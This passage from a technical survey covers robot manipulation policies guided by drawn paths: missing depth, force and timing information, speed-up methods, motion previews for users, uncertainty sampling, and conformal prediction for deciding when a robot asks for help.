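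Grip force is also hard to judge from an image. A full bottle of water may look almost the same as an empty one, but it needs a much firmer grip. In *OmniUMI* (2026), a policy trained without grip-force readings failed to lift a full bottle, while one trained with them lifted it and put it on a tray.

Joint positions can be just as uninformative. In *Touch2Trace*, Grimaldi, Klee and colleagues (2026) trained a robot hand to feed a cable between its thumb and index finger without a camera. With joint positions alone, the hand moved the cable an average of 0.2 cm and never reached the 10 cm that counted as success. With pressure sensors on the fingertips, the average was 20.1 cm and the success rate was 93%.

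Fragile objects need an upper limit on force as well. *Contact-Grounded Policy* includes a simulated egg that breaks when the force on it passes a set threshold. Under a score like HAMSTER's, which checks only whether the object reaches the container, a policy could break the egg and still get full marks.

Forces are easy to state in words or numbers, but a drawn path has no place for them. *Contact Harness* (2026) gives a VLM agent written instructions for contact tasks. To put a bowl on a plate, the agent should stop at about 2 N when finding the table, and release the bowl after the upward force has risen by 1 to 2 N. For tipping up a box against a wall, the prompt sets a default limit of 10 N and explains that too little force lets the fingertips slip, while too much pins the box.

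### What the path formats leave out about time

RT-Trajectory's colours show relative progress but not total duration. Suppose the red value rises by 0.1 over a 6 cm stretch. The arm covers that stretch in a tenth of the episode, so it moves at 20 cm per second if the episode lasts 3 seconds and 2 cm per second if it lasts 30.

HAMSTER's planner learns from paths that contain even less timing information, because Li and colleagues reduce them to two to five points for a short task. The remaining points mark bends in the path and gripper actions, so a pause on a straight stretch is not recorded.

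By contrast, Lee and colleagues space the points of MolmoAct's trace evenly in time. With the maximum of five points, each segment represents a quarter of the remaining time, so a longer segment means faster movement across the image. The trace still does not specify the total time, and a user who draws a new one may not know that the spacing of the points indicated speed during training.

H-VLA's more detailed targets specify where the gripper should be at the next event, but they don't specify when it should get there either. Its second model always predicts the same number of future movements, however far away the target is, and runs again if the arm hasn't arrived.

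### Speed inherited from the operators

An imitation policy usually moves at about the speed of its demonstrations. *SAIL* (Ranawaka Arachchige, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured this for a diffusion policy on five simulated tasks. The policy's successful rollouts ran at 0.97 to 1.08 times the demonstration speed.

Operators are slow partly because controlling a robot remotely is awkward. *SpeedTuning* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from ALOHA, a widely used two-armed system. An operator needs over 15 seconds to cut tape and stick it to a box, and over 22 seconds to fit a velcro shoe onto a foot. People can do either task by hand in under 5 seconds. A policy trained on these recordings would therefore take at least three or four times as long as a person, even if nobody wanted it to be slow.

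A slow default is often harmless, and it may suit a user who wants time to stop the arm. But the user can't tell from the speed whether the task needed care or the demonstrator was struggling with the controls. The same policy may also move too fast through a step that is risky with a fragile object, because the demonstrators used a sturdier one.

### Running faster than the demonstrations

The simplest way to speed up a policy is to send its actions to the arm at a higher rate. Ranawaka Arachchige and colleagues compared this with their method, SAIL, which slows down for delicate steps and uses a controller that follows fast motions more closely. The table gives success rates and, in brackets, the speed of successful rollouts relative to the demonstrations.

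| Simulated task | Normal speed | Simple speed-up | SAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 100% (1.08×) | 95% (1.59×) | 100% (3.98×) |
| Can | 97% (1.05×) | 87% (2.48×) | 92% (3.20×) |
| Square | 83% (0.99×) | 55% (2.20×) | 86% (1.18×) |
| Stack | 100% (0.98×) | 98% (2.28×) | 98% (3.47×) |
| Mug | 68% (0.97×) | 56% (1.74×) | 72% (2.09×) |

How much speed lowers the success rate depends heavily on the task. Stacking was almost as reliable at more than twice the speed, while success on Square, which needs precise alignment, fell by 28 percentage points. SAIL avoided that loss mostly because it completed Square only 18% faster than the demonstrations.

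The researchers ran seven tasks on real robots, ten times each with both fast methods. SAIL succeeded in 48 of 70 attempts and the simple speed-up in 34. The exception was wiping a board, where SAIL succeeded seven times and the simple speed-up nine. A gap of two successes in ten attempts is too small to show a real difference. Ranawaka Arachchige and colleagues suggest that SAIL's stiff controller couldn't adjust to sustained contact at high speed.

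The training targets could be another reason. SAIL learns the positions the arm reached in the demonstrations instead of the ones the operator commanded. This helps it move fast, and switching back to commanded positions cut its success rate on Square by 55%. But learning only the reached positions discards the gap between the two, which contains information about how hard the operator pressed, so a training choice that improves timing may make the force worse.

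SpeedTuning learns by trial and error how fast to move. Yuan and colleagues keep the original imitation policy and train a second network to choose a speed multiplier, *v*, for the policy's actions. The second network receives one reward for completing the task and another for speed, equal to *αv*<sup>*β*</sup>, where *α* and *β* are constants the researchers choose. SpeedTuning made the robot more than 2.4 times faster on average across six tasks, with what Yuan and colleagues call an adequate success rate.

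When the robot pours almonds into a container, the network moves quickly while opening the lid and picking up the can, slows down to pour, then speeds up again to put the can back. The task takes 200 time steps instead of 500, or 4 seconds instead of 10. The network learned where to slow down, but *α* and *β* determine how much risk of failure is accepted in exchange for speed. A large *β* weighted speed so heavily that the robot succeeded less often. A user with a full cup might want a different balance from a factory packing almonds, and a drawn path can't specify that balance.

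*DemoSpeedup* (2025) changes the demonstrations instead. It first trains a policy at normal speed and measures how much its possible actions vary at each moment. It then speeds up the demonstrations most where the variation is greatest, and trains a new policy on the result. The new policies ran up to three times faster and completed as many tasks or more. The method relies on precise steps leaving little room for variation, so it may fail if demonstrators did a delicate step in several different ways.

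A policy can do poorly at high speeds even when its training demonstrations include them. *Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?* (2026) compares policies with the expert they learned from, across the range of speeds in the demonstrations. The best policy matched the expert at normal speed but fell 31 percentage points behind at double speed. Increasing the demonstrations from 50 to 297 raised success at normal speed from 27% to 100% but barely changed success at double speed, so testing at only one speed can overstate a policy's reliability.

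### Spills, slips and collisions

Speed changes the forces in a task as well as its duration. Suppose the arm carries a cup of water 60 cm sideways, speeding up steadily for the first half and slowing down steadily for the second. The acceleration is 4*d*/*T*², where *d* is the distance and *T* the time. Over 3 seconds it is 0.27 m/s², which tilts the surface of the water by about 1.6°. Over 1 second it is 2.4 m/s², and the tilt is about 14°. If the cup is 8 cm wide and the water is 5 mm below the rim, it spills at about 7° even without sloshing, so the faster motion spills the water even though the drawn path is the same.

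A faster lift also needs more grip. Two fingers hold an object by friction if 2*μN* ≥ *m*(*g* + *a*), where *μ* is the coefficient of friction, *N* the force of each finger, *m* the object's mass, *g* gravity and *a* the upward acceleration. For a 0.5 kg bottle with a friction coefficient of 0.5, each finger needs about 4.9 N to hold the bottle still and 6.1 N to lift it at 2.4 m/s². A gripper set to 5 N would drop the bottle during that lift, and the user might blame the grasp angle.

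Ranawaka Arachchige and colleagues observed similar failures at high speed. Jerky motion made a robot drop fruit, and in simulation the extra momentum sometimes threw a can out of the workspace. Their method corrects for changes in how the arm moves but not in how objects respond.

Near people, speed and force become a safety problem. If a moving arm with effective mass *m* hits something that behaves like a spring of stiffness *k*, and all its energy of motion goes into the spring, the peak force is

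*F* = *v*√(*mk*)

where *v* is the arm's speed. Suppose *m* is 4 kg and *k* is 10,000 N/m. At 2 cm per second, the peak is 4 N, and at 20 cm per second it is 40 N. Those are the average speeds of an arm that covers 60 cm in 30 seconds and in 3 seconds, so two motions that look alike in RT-Trajectory's format can differ tenfold in how hard they hit.

The arm can also keep pushing after the impact. If a person's hand is trapped against a table and the target moves 10 cm past it, the 500 N/m arm presses with up to 50 N unless something stops it. A controller can limit this force whatever the policy commands. For example, UMI-FT enforced safety thresholds of 25 N in the direction of the grip and 20 N in other directions for its whiteboard task. A limit for contact with people would have to depend on which part of the body the arm might touch, how sharp the object in the gripper is, and whether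 the person can move away.

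## Showing the user the motion before it happens

When a robot is about to hand someone a knife blade-first, the person may not find out until the wrist turns. A completion is *silent* when the user doesn't learn of it in time to object, and a user who is watching the arm often finds out too late. If a person needs half a second to notice a problem and press a stop button, an arm moving at 20 cm per second travels another 10 cm in that time.

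Some systems, such as RT-Trajectory's 2D version, show nothing about the completion. Others show part of it but leave out the dimension that matters. *Evaluating the Impact of Adaptive Extended Reality on Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) describes a headset display with a see-through copy of the arm in its final pose, so the user learns where the arm will stop but not how it will get there. A display can also give the right information in a form the user can't interpret, such as a wrist orientation written as three angles.

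An incomplete display may be worse than none, because a user who sees nothing wrong in it may assume that nothing is wrong.

### Why a line on the same image can't reveal the depth

The easiest preview to build shows the gripper's planned motion as a line on the camera image the user drew on, but it can't reveal an error in depth. Any motion that follows the user's path projects onto that path in the image, so the two lines coincide whatever the gripper's depth.

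In the earlier example with a 600-pixel focal length, a gripper 0.8 m from the camera and one 1.2 m away could both match the same drawn point. The preview would show them at the same pixel, so the user would see a perfect match either way, even if one of the motions hit a shelf.

The preview can catch a policy that departs from the drawing, for example by heading for the wrong bowl. But it checks only what the user already specified, so it can't reveal a bad wrist angle or too much force.

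Hwang and colleagues draw planners' paths from two viewpoints to show that a single view can hide depth errors. The paths from Gemini 3.0 Pro and RoboBrain 2.5 look reasonable in the first view but have large depth errors in the second. HAMSTER's path on the real arm also looks plausible in the first view, but in the second it lies along the surfaces of the scene. These are selected examples, so they don't establish how often such errors are hidden. They also show only the planner's path, which the low-level policy may correct or make worse.

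Asking more people to check the line wouldn't catch errors in its height. Lee and colleagues had people compare paths that MolmoAct, HAMSTER and two general-purpose models drew on 30 photographs. Over more than 1,000 votes, people clearly preferred MolmoAct's paths. The voters could judge whether a path led to the right object, but they had no way to judge its height.

A preview on the same image can show depth if it includes more than the path, such as a vertical line from the gripper down to the table. Suppose the same kind of camera is 80 cm above the table and points straight at a gripper that is 20 cm above the table and 60 cm away horizontally. The line would be about 86 pixels long in the image. If the gripper appeared at the same pixel but were touching the table, the line would have no length.

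*AimBot* (Dai, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar mark. It draws a line from the gripper to the nearest surface in the direction the gripper points, and uses colour to show whether the gripper is open. On the wrist camera's image, it draws a crosshair whose arms grow longer as the surface gets closer. The marks are meant to help policies, and with them π0 succeeded in 43 of 50 attempts at real tasks, up from 27. They show the gripper's current pose, but software could also draw them for a predicted pose. It is not yet known whether people would read them correctly.

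### What other displays could show

A second viewpoint shows depth directly if it differs enough from the first. Suppose the policy aims 20 cm too far along a ray from the first camera, and a second camera with the same lens is 1 m from the intended point. If the second camera faces at right angles to the ray, the error shifts the point by 120 pixels in its image. If its direction differs from the ray by only 10°, the shift is about 17 pixels, which a user could mistake for a slip of the hand.

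On a monitor, the user can rotate a 3D scene to view the planned motion from any angle. With a mixed-reality headset, which adds computer graphics to the wearer's view of the room, the user can walk around the motion instead.

*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a headset to show where a policy will move the two tips of the gripper. One tip has a blue trail and the other a red one, and the gap between the trails shows whether the gripper is open. If the wrist makes a half-turn, the two colours swap sides, so a user could notice that the knife is about to turn round.

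The positions of the two fingertips don't fully determine the gripper's orientation, because the hand can rotate around the line through them without moving either one. A gripper that reaches down to a mug's handle can therefore look the same at the moment of the grasp as one that reaches in from the side. Drawing the whole gripper would remove this ambiguity.

The trails also encode speed, because successive points are a twentieth of a second apart. At 20 cm per second the points are 1 cm apart, and at 2 cm per second they are 1 mm apart. An animation at true speed would be easier to read. *RUMI* (2026) offers slight evidence that people respond to this kind of cue. Five people with little experience of controlling robots moved more slowly when they could see a projected robot catching up with them, but they were recording demonstrations rather than checking a preview.

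Force is harder to display. The 500 N/m arm in the earlier example presses on a table with 5 N when its target is 1 cm below the surface, so a preview of the targets would show a path running through the table, which a user could easily take for a mistake. A number in newtons would be clearer, but software can display one in advance only if the policy predicts a force or the controller has a force setting.

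Showing everything at once could also make the important part hard to notice. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) describes a system that learns from expert feedback when to show or hide a robot's path and destination, to limit unnecessary information. If the system hid a height that the user cared about, the user would again not see what height the policy had chosen.

### Do previews help people?

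The most direct evidence comes from *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays* (Rosen, Whitney and colleagues, 2017), in which 32 people judged whether a robot arm would hit blocks on a table. Each person judged the same 14 motions in three ways. They first watched the real arm and pressed a stop button if they expected a collision. They then used a headset and a monitor, with half of them starting on each. The headset showed the arm's future poses over the real table, and the monitor showed the same poses in a scanned 3D scene that people could rotate.

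All 14 motions had the same start and end, so a display of the final pose alone would have been useless.

| Display | Correct judgements | Sensitivity (*d′*) | Mean time per motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headset | 76% | 1.79 | 11.95 s |
| Monitor with 3D scene | 66% | 0.94 | 19.39 s |
| No preview | 60% | 0.82 | Not comparable |

Sensitivity measures how well people distinguish colliding motions from safe ones, after allowing for any tendency to favour one answer. A score of 0 means they can't tell the difference. The abstract gives the headset's time saving as 62%, but the headset reduced the mean time by only 38%. The 62% is how much longer people took with the monitor than with the headset.

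The monitor's result is more worrying for designers of drawing interfaces. The monitor showed the complete motion in 3D, from any angle, yet people did only slightly better than with no preview, and the difference could be due to chance. People had trouble interpreting what they saw, and many found it cumbersome and confusing to move around the scene with a mouse.

Even with the headset, people misjudged about a quarter of the motions, compared with the half expected from random guessing. The test without a preview always came first, so practice with the same motions may explain some of the later improvement. Practice shouldn't affect the comparison between headset and monitor, because their order alternated. The headset also drew virtual objects in front of real ones that should have hidden them, which would make it hard to see whether a gripper stops at a surface or goes 1 cm into it. Rosen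 and colleagues tested only collisions, so their results don't show whether people would notice a bad wrist angle or an unsafe speed.

A headset can also help people draw the path. Taki, Kobayashi and Uranishi (2026), in *MRReP*, asked 16 people to draw a wheeled robot's routes to match tape on the floor. Each person drew with hand gestures in a headset and with a mouse on a laptop map, and half started with each method. The researchers scored the routes with F1, which combines how much of the drawn route was on target with how much of the target it covered.

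| Median result | Headset | Laptop |
|---|---|---|
| F1, straight route | 88.1% | 70.3% |
| F1, route with turns | 83.4% | 56.5% |
| Usability (higher is better) | 75.0 | 51.3 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 47.7 | 61.5 |
| Time, straight route | 53.0 s | 29.6 s |

Each point on a floor map is one place in the room, so the map doesn't have the depth problem. The laptop was probably less accurate because it's hard to match the map to the room. The task also favoured the headset, since people could trace the tape directly. Drawing in the room could help more with a robot arm, because a flat drawing of the arm's path lacks depth, but Taki and colleagues didn't test an arm.

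### Often there is no full motion to show

Rosen and colleagues could display the complete motion because a planner had computed it before the arm moved. RT-Trajectory, MolmoAct and 3D HAMSTER instead use *closed-loop* policies, which compute each movement or short run of movements from new camera images. Such a run, called an *action chunk*, has 20 steps in 3D HAMSTER and 8 in MolmoAct after the model has adapted to a new task. When the arm starts moving, these policies haven't yet computed the heights and wrist angles for the rest of the task.

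The preview in Jiang and colleagues' system covers only 1.5 seconds of motion, because their policies predict 30 steps at 20 steps per second. The policies replace this prediction every half-second. If the arm moves at 20 cm per second, the preview reaches 30 cm ahead, but the arm follows only the first 10 cm before the plan can change. If the robot carries a cup 60 cm at that speed, the user never sees the whole motion at once.

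Even a short preview can reveal an error. In one task, a robot had to put a carrot into a pot. The preview showed the arm heading for the pot before it had picked up the carrot, and the operator took over.

Jiang and colleagues measured how well policies performed after retraining on the operators' corrections, not how reliably people noticed such errors. With ordinary imitation, corrections made using the preview had no consistent advantage over those made without it. Success with the preview was equal on one task, higher on two, and lower on towel folding, at 40% against 48%.

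When training also taught the policy to avoid the predictions that operators overrode, the preview corrections did better on all four tasks, by 8 to 32 percentage points. One likely reason is that operators with the headset could see the predictions they were rejecting, so the result is indirect evidence that the preview helped them recognise bad motions.

A preview is also only one possible future if the policy samples its actions.

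### Simulated and generated previews

To preview a whole rollout of a closed-loop policy, software has to predict the camera images as well as the actions. If the policy predicts a new chunk of actions every half-second, a ten-second motion needs 20 chunks, and all but the first depend on images the camera hasn't taken yet.

A simulator can show the user the robot's motion in advance if it contains an accurate copy of the scene. The copy also needs properties that a camera doesn't record, such as a bottle's weight and surface friction. If either is wrong, the simulated gripper may hold a bottle that the real one drops.

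Video-generating models don't require anyone to build a copy of the scene. *WoW* (2025) describes one that takes past camera frames and a sequence of robot actions, and generates a video of the robot carrying them out. In principle, an engineer could feed the last generated frame back to the policy, get the next chunk of actions, and repeat until the task ends. Errors in the images could then lead to errors in the actions, which would lead to worse images. *WoW* warns that the motions in generated videos may not be safe or realistic for a robot to execute.

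Another kind of model generates the video from a drawn path, as in *Learning Video Generation for Robotic Manipulation with Collaborative Trajectory Control* (2025). The video model has to fill in the missing depth from its own training data, and the robot's policy was trained on different data. The user might therefore approve a video in which the gripper lifts a cup, then watch the real arm push it across the table. The paper's model also works only in two dimensions and can distort objects in unfamiliar scenes.

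One solution is to make the robot copy the preview video. *Dream.exe* (2026) tests this in simulation by recovering a 3D path from generated video. Small depth errors near the robot's hand can cause large errors in the path. The depth estimates also have no absolute scale, so the researchers must align them with known depths in the first frame.

*GenVid2Robot* (2026) adds a check before the robot moves. It tracks points on an object through the video and tests whether a single rigid 3D motion could explain how they all move. This check should reject a video in which a cup stretches, but it can accept one in which the cup moves rigidly to the wrong height. The system also works out a real grasp separately and combines it with the motion from the video, so a user who approves the video hasn't approved how the gripper will hold the cup.

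### Plans the user can edit

A system can also display the plan it is working from. For example, software can show MolmoAct's trace alongside an image of the scene's depth, made from the model's depth tokens. Neither shows how far away the gripper will be when it is in mid-air, so the two together are not a full three-dimensional plan, although they look like one.

*Action-Sketcher* (Tan, Co and colleagues, 2026) uses a more detailed plan. For each subtask, the model draws boxes around objects, points to touch or aim for, and arrows for the motion. Some arrows show the axis and direction of a rotation. The user can see that the robot will tilt a teapot and which way, but not how far, because the arrow doesn't include an angle.

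The researchers let a person pause the robot and edit these sketches before it acted. The share of subtasks completed rose from 52% to 75% for tidying a table, from 67% to 85.5% for picking and placing, and from 27.6% to 44% for pouring tea. Of the failures they analyzed without this help, 61% came from a wrong sketch and 19% from the action stage, so a person could find many of the errors in the image. More than half of the pouring subtasks still failed with this help, which may be partly because pouring depends on height and tilt angle, and the sketch doesn't specify either.

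### Do the actions follow the displayed plan?

Reading or editing a plan helps only if the robot acts on it. Action-Sketcher's results suggest that the robot does, since the edits improved performance and removing the sketches reduced success at stacking blocks from 34.5% to 9.8%.

In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a very different result for DeepThinkVLA, a robot policy that writes out its reasoning as text before each chunk of ten actions. They searched the text for intentions to grasp or release an object, then measured in simulation whether the gripper's fingers moved to match. The fingers moved in the stated direction in 9.0% of cases and in the opposite direction in 14.9%. In the other 76.1%, the fingers moved by no more than 2 mm.

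The 9.0% figure probably understates the policy's performance. A gripper may still be on its way to an object when the text mentions grasping it, and ten actions may not be enough to reach it. Travel time is a weaker explanation for the cases where the fingers did move, because only 37.5% of those movements were in the stated direction.

The researchers also replaced the policy's reasoning text before it acted. Over 100 episodes, the policy succeeded 86% of the time with its own reasoning, 89% with corrected reasoning, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no reasoning. These differences are small enough to be chance. When the researchers reversed the stated action, for example from "grasp" to "release", the policy still succeeded 91% of the time. It should have failed much more often if it had followed the reversed text.

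Editing the text changed the gripper commands in roughly a fifth to a quarter of the edited chunks, but the changes didn't match the meaning of the edits. A user who read "now grasping the cup" would therefore learn little about what the gripper was going to do.

This isn't true of every model that displays its reasoning. Karnik and colleagues ran a similar study on Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model. In one example, the model's reasoning mentioned a green light for traffic going straight, although the car was approaching a yellow arrow for its left turn. When the researchers substituted reasoning that called for a stop, the car slowed down. Across 300 difficult simulated drives, a method that corrects the reasoning as the model writes it reduced collisions from 15.3% to 10.7%. The same method made DeepThinkVLA's statements about its grasp much more accurate, but its success rate stayed at about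 78%.

MolmoAct's bowl test doesn't show whether the arm follows the model's own trace, because the model skips generating one when a user draws a trace. The arm might follow a user's line closely and the model's own trace only loosely. A direct test would let MolmoAct generate a trace, move some of its points before the model produces any actions, and measure whether the gripper's path shifts with them.

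## Measuring how far a policy is guessing, and when it should ask

A preview shows one motion the policy might make. Sampling many motions from the same starting point shows which parts vary by chance.

### Sampling one drawing many times

The test keeps the camera image, the robot's position and the drawn path the same and changes only the random noise that a diffusion or flow-matching policy starts from. A policy that always gives the same action for the same image will show no spread, so the test can't measure how far it is guessing. If the system also samples the path, an engineer has to freeze it first. Zhong and colleagues describe how GT-VLA generates a new path every few action chunks, which would mix variation in the path with variation in the policy.

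An action chunk covers only part of a motion, so measuring the peak height of the whole motion requires simulated or generated camera images, as a full preview does.

The samples run at different speeds, so comparing them step by step would confuse timing with height. At step ten, one sample may be lifting the cup while another is still closing the fingers. All of them should follow the same line on the image, so software can compare them at the same fraction of the line, such as halfway along. This alignment removes the timing, so the software has to record each sample's duration first.

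Each dimension needs its own measure, because a single score would have to add centimetres to degrees, and small differences in position could hide the fact that a knife sometimes turns round. The measure can be the standard deviation in centimetres for depth or height, the largest angle between any two samples for orientation, and the ratio of the longest sample to the shortest for duration. Force can be estimated from the sampled targets. If these lie between 0.5 and 2.5 cm below a rigid table's surface, the 500 N/m arm from the earlier example would press with 2.5 to 12.5 N.

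Suppose software takes 20 samples in each of two scenes. The peak heights lie between 12 and 13 cm above the table in the first scene and between 9 and 16 cm in the second. If the heights follow a bell curve, their standard deviations are probably about 0.3 and 1.9 cm. If the cup must rise 11 cm to clear a row of glasses, all 20 samples in the first scene are high enough, but perhaps 6 in the second are too low.

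Six out of 20 is 30%, but with so few samples the 95% confidence interval runs from 12% to 54%. Rare behaviour may not appear at all: if the policy takes a low route 5% of the time, 36% of 20-sample tests will contain no example of it.

The range also doesn't show how the samples are distributed. Ten samples at 9 cm and ten at 16 cm have the same range as 20 samples spread evenly between those heights. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) argue that variance is misleading too, because a capable policy may have two good grasps and use either. They instead sort the sampled positions into bins and calculate the entropy. With bins 1 cm wide, the two clusters give 1 bit, and an even spread over seven bins gives 2.8 bits.

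Low entropy is a reasonable sign that the policy is acting competently. But the two-cluster case is also the one where a user is most likely to have a preference, and the robot can easily ask whether they want low or high. Römer and colleagues calculate the entropy from end-effector positions alone, so it wouldn't capture changes in orientation, such as a knife turning round.

Taking dozens of samples before every movement is slow. *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (Rao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a single sample to measure how much a flow-matching policy's route from starting noise to an action bends. If only one action is possible, a perfectly trained policy goes to it in a straight line from any starting noise. If several are possible, the route tends to bend. Across 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the rank correlation between the bend and the sampled spread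 ranged from 0.38 to 0.83. The bend is only one number, so it can't show whether the height or the wrist angle is in doubt. *LM-X* (2026) describes a policy that learns to output a variance along with each action.

### Why a policy can be consistent and wrong

The method's main weakness is that it measures only how consistent the policy is. If all the demonstrators passed 5 cm above the table, the policy will stay near 5 cm even for a user who wants 20 cm, and its samples will show almost no spread.

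The spread can also be low when the demonstrators disagreed. In *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*, Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained policies on an artificial task with four equally good groups of actions for every observation, using 1,000 examples per training set. When every example had a different observation, the policy learned one action for each and ignored the other three groups. Increasing the number of samples from 10 to 100 hardly helped. When the training set had only 10 observations with 100 actions each, the policy used all four groups about equally.

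This agrees with Pan and colleagues' finding that the sampled motions in Push-T all went to the same side. The result also depends on the amount of data. With 100,000 examples, the policy recovered all four groups even from one action per observation. Chia and colleagues recommend asking the demonstrator for several actions from exactly the same state, which is easy in a simulator, but with a person and a real mug, someone has to put everything back each time.

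### Uncertain policies and ambiguous requests

A request is ambiguous if several motions fit it but the user would accept only some of them. A policy is uncertain if it would produce noticeably different actions from the same input. A request can be ambiguous without the policy being uncertain, and vice versa.

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) gives an example of a policy that responds consistently to an ambiguous request. A user tells a robot to put a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand. Every sampled motion puts it in the right-hand hole, even though the user may be left-handed.

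A policy's sampled actions can scatter even when the request is clear, if the task is unfamiliar to the policy. A user might specify the path, height and wrist angle for picking up an oddly shaped tool, but the samples might still scatter if the policy has never handled that tool. Rao and colleagues found widely scattered actions when π0.5 faced situations unlike its training data, often after a collision. Asking the user wouldn't help here, because they have already said what they want. The robot needs a demonstration, or someone else needs to do the job.

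Some spread in a policy's samples needs no response. Rao and colleagues also found that π0.5's samples diverged as the gripper was about to grasp a mug, because the policy could close its fingers a moment earlier or later, a difference few users would care about.

### Probes that change the input

Other tests change something in the scene or the drawing and check whether the completion changes too. They can reveal a problem even in a policy with no spread.

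One such probe is to redraw the same motion from another camera's view. The engineer records the three-dimensional motion the policy makes from the first drawing, projects it as a line onto the second camera's image, and gives the policy that image and line. The first motion matches both drawings. If the policy lifts the cup to 20 cm from the second drawing instead of 5 cm, the height depends on the camera's position.

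That isn't always a fault, because the second line rules out a different set of motions, so the most likely match for the first drawing may not be the most likely match for the second. A user would still want to know that moving the camera changes the clearance. The policy also has to work from both viewpoints. This probe is more a proposal than an established test. HAMSTER's trials from a new camera position counted successes, so they don't show whether heights or wrist angles changed.

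Another probe is to move an object that shouldn't matter, such as a bowl in the far corner, and rerun the policy with the same starting noise. Any large change in height or wrist angle then comes from moving the bowl. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) adds objects that the instruction doesn't mention and that don't block the robot's usual route, then uses the resulting rollouts to train and calibrate a failure detector. The same scenes could test whether a completion stays the same when irrelevant objects are added.

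An engineer can also change something that should matter, such as adding "keep the cup level" to the instruction, and check whether the motion changes. This check is needed because a policy can encode an instruction that has little effect on its behaviour. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could identify the type of prompt from the late layers of each language-capable policy with over 99% accuracy, although the policies behaved largely the same whatever the prompt.

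Software can also compare the chosen value with the training data. Suppose the policy picks a height of 5 cm, and the software finds 100 demonstrations with a similar line in a similar scene. If 30 of them went to 20 cm, people evidently had reasons to go higher, and the robot can offer that option even if all its own samples stay low. If none went below 8 cm, the policy is extrapolating. A typical value may still be wrong for this user, and if all the demonstrators did the same thing, the comparison, like sampling, won't reveal other options.

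It also needs enough demonstrations. *Shades of Success* (2026), which scores how well a robot performs a task, shows the problem with using only five. Position and orientation together have six dimensions, but five demonstrations can vary around their mean in at most four independent directions. At least two directions therefore look fixed even if the task allows variation in them, and the method penalised good motions for varying in those directions.

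### When a question is worth its cost

Asking about everything would make the drawing pointless. A simple rule is to ask when

*p* × *C*<sub>mismatch</sub> > *C*<sub>question</sub>

where *p* is the probability that the completion isn't what the user wants, and the two costs are in the same units. Suppose a mismatch costs 10 and a question costs 1. At *p* = 30%, the expected loss from going ahead is 3, so the robot should ask. At 5%, it is 0.5, so the robot should go ahead. The threshold is 10%.

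In the scene with the 7 cm range, even the lower end of the confidence interval, 12%, is above this threshold. If only 1 of the 20 samples had been too low, the interval would have run from 0.1% to 25%, and the samples alone wouldn't have been enough to tell whether the true rate was above the threshold.

The rule assumes that the user's answer always prevents the mismatch. If it prevents only a quarter of mismatches, asking at *p* = 30% reduces the expected penalty by 0.75 but adds a penalty of 1 for the question itself.

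Combining questions can also help. Suppose depth, orientation, force and duration each have an independent 5% chance of being wrong, with a penalty of 10 for failure and 1 for asking a question. None is worth a separate question, but the chance that at least one is wrong is 18.5%, so a single question that could cover all four would avoid an expected penalty of 1.85. *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026) goes further with a robot that plans several steps ahead, weighing what each question or action would reveal against its penalty.

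When a mistake could injure someone, the threshold becomes too low to check by sampling. If handing over a knife blade first is 1,000 times as bad as asking a question, the robot should ask whenever the chance of doing so is above 0.1%. Showing that the chance is lower would take about 3,000 samples with no blade-first handover, and these would still cover only the policy's variation. Asking every time or fixing the knife's orientation with a rule would be more sensible.

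Finding *p* is the hard part. The share of bad samples is a usable estimate only if the software can identify what the user would call bad, as with the glasses. A model's own assessment is also unreliable. *CLARA* (2026), which tests how vision-language models handle vague requests, found that they tend to overestimate their understanding unless something prompts them to ask.

### Conformal prediction: how KnowNo decides

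*Conformal prediction* turns unreliable confidence scores into a guarantee by checking them against cases with known answers. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced it for robots that plan with a language model, in a system called KnowNo.

1. The language model reads the instruction and a description of the scene, and writes four possible next steps. The software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here".
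2. The model gives each option a confidence between 0 and 1.
3. Beforehand, people label the correct option in a set of calibration scenarios, typically 400. Each scenario gets a score of 1 minus the model's confidence in the correct option, so a high score means that the model did badly.
4. The software sorts the *N* scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (*N* + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, where ε is the error rate the user will tolerate. With 400 scenarios and ε = 0.15, this is the 341st score. Call it *q*.
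5. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − *q*. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks the user to choose.

Suppose *q* is 0.8, so an option stays only if its confidence is at least 0.2. If the model gives "plastic bowl" 0.55 and "metal bowl" 0.35, both remain and the robot asks. If it gives them 0.9 and 0.05, the robot goes ahead with the plastic bowl.

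The correct option remains in at least 85% of new scenarios if they come from the same distribution as the calibration scenarios. This holds even if the model's confidences are poor, because a worse model gets a lower confidence threshold and the robot asks more often. Ren and colleagues use a slightly stricter setting so that the guarantee holds with 99% probability for the particular calibration set they collected.

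KnowNo needed 10–24% less human help than the baseline methods, but it still asked for help often. When a real arm sorted toy food with a target success rate of 75%, it succeeded in 74% of trials and asked for help at least once in 92%. Without help, it succeeded in 38%.

The guarantee covers the choice of plan and assumes that the robot can carry it out. In a kitchen test with a target of 85%, KnowNo chose a correct plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks. Height, wrist angle and grip are part of carrying out the plan, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

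The target is also an average over scenarios. If a tenth of users are left-handed, a robot could choose the wrong hand for all of them and still meet a 90% target.

### From a list of options to continuous motion

Some successors to KnowNo still treat planning as a series of multiple-choice questions, including *CoFineLLM* (2025), which fine-tunes the language model for conformal prediction. Choosing a height is different because there is no list of options to pick from.

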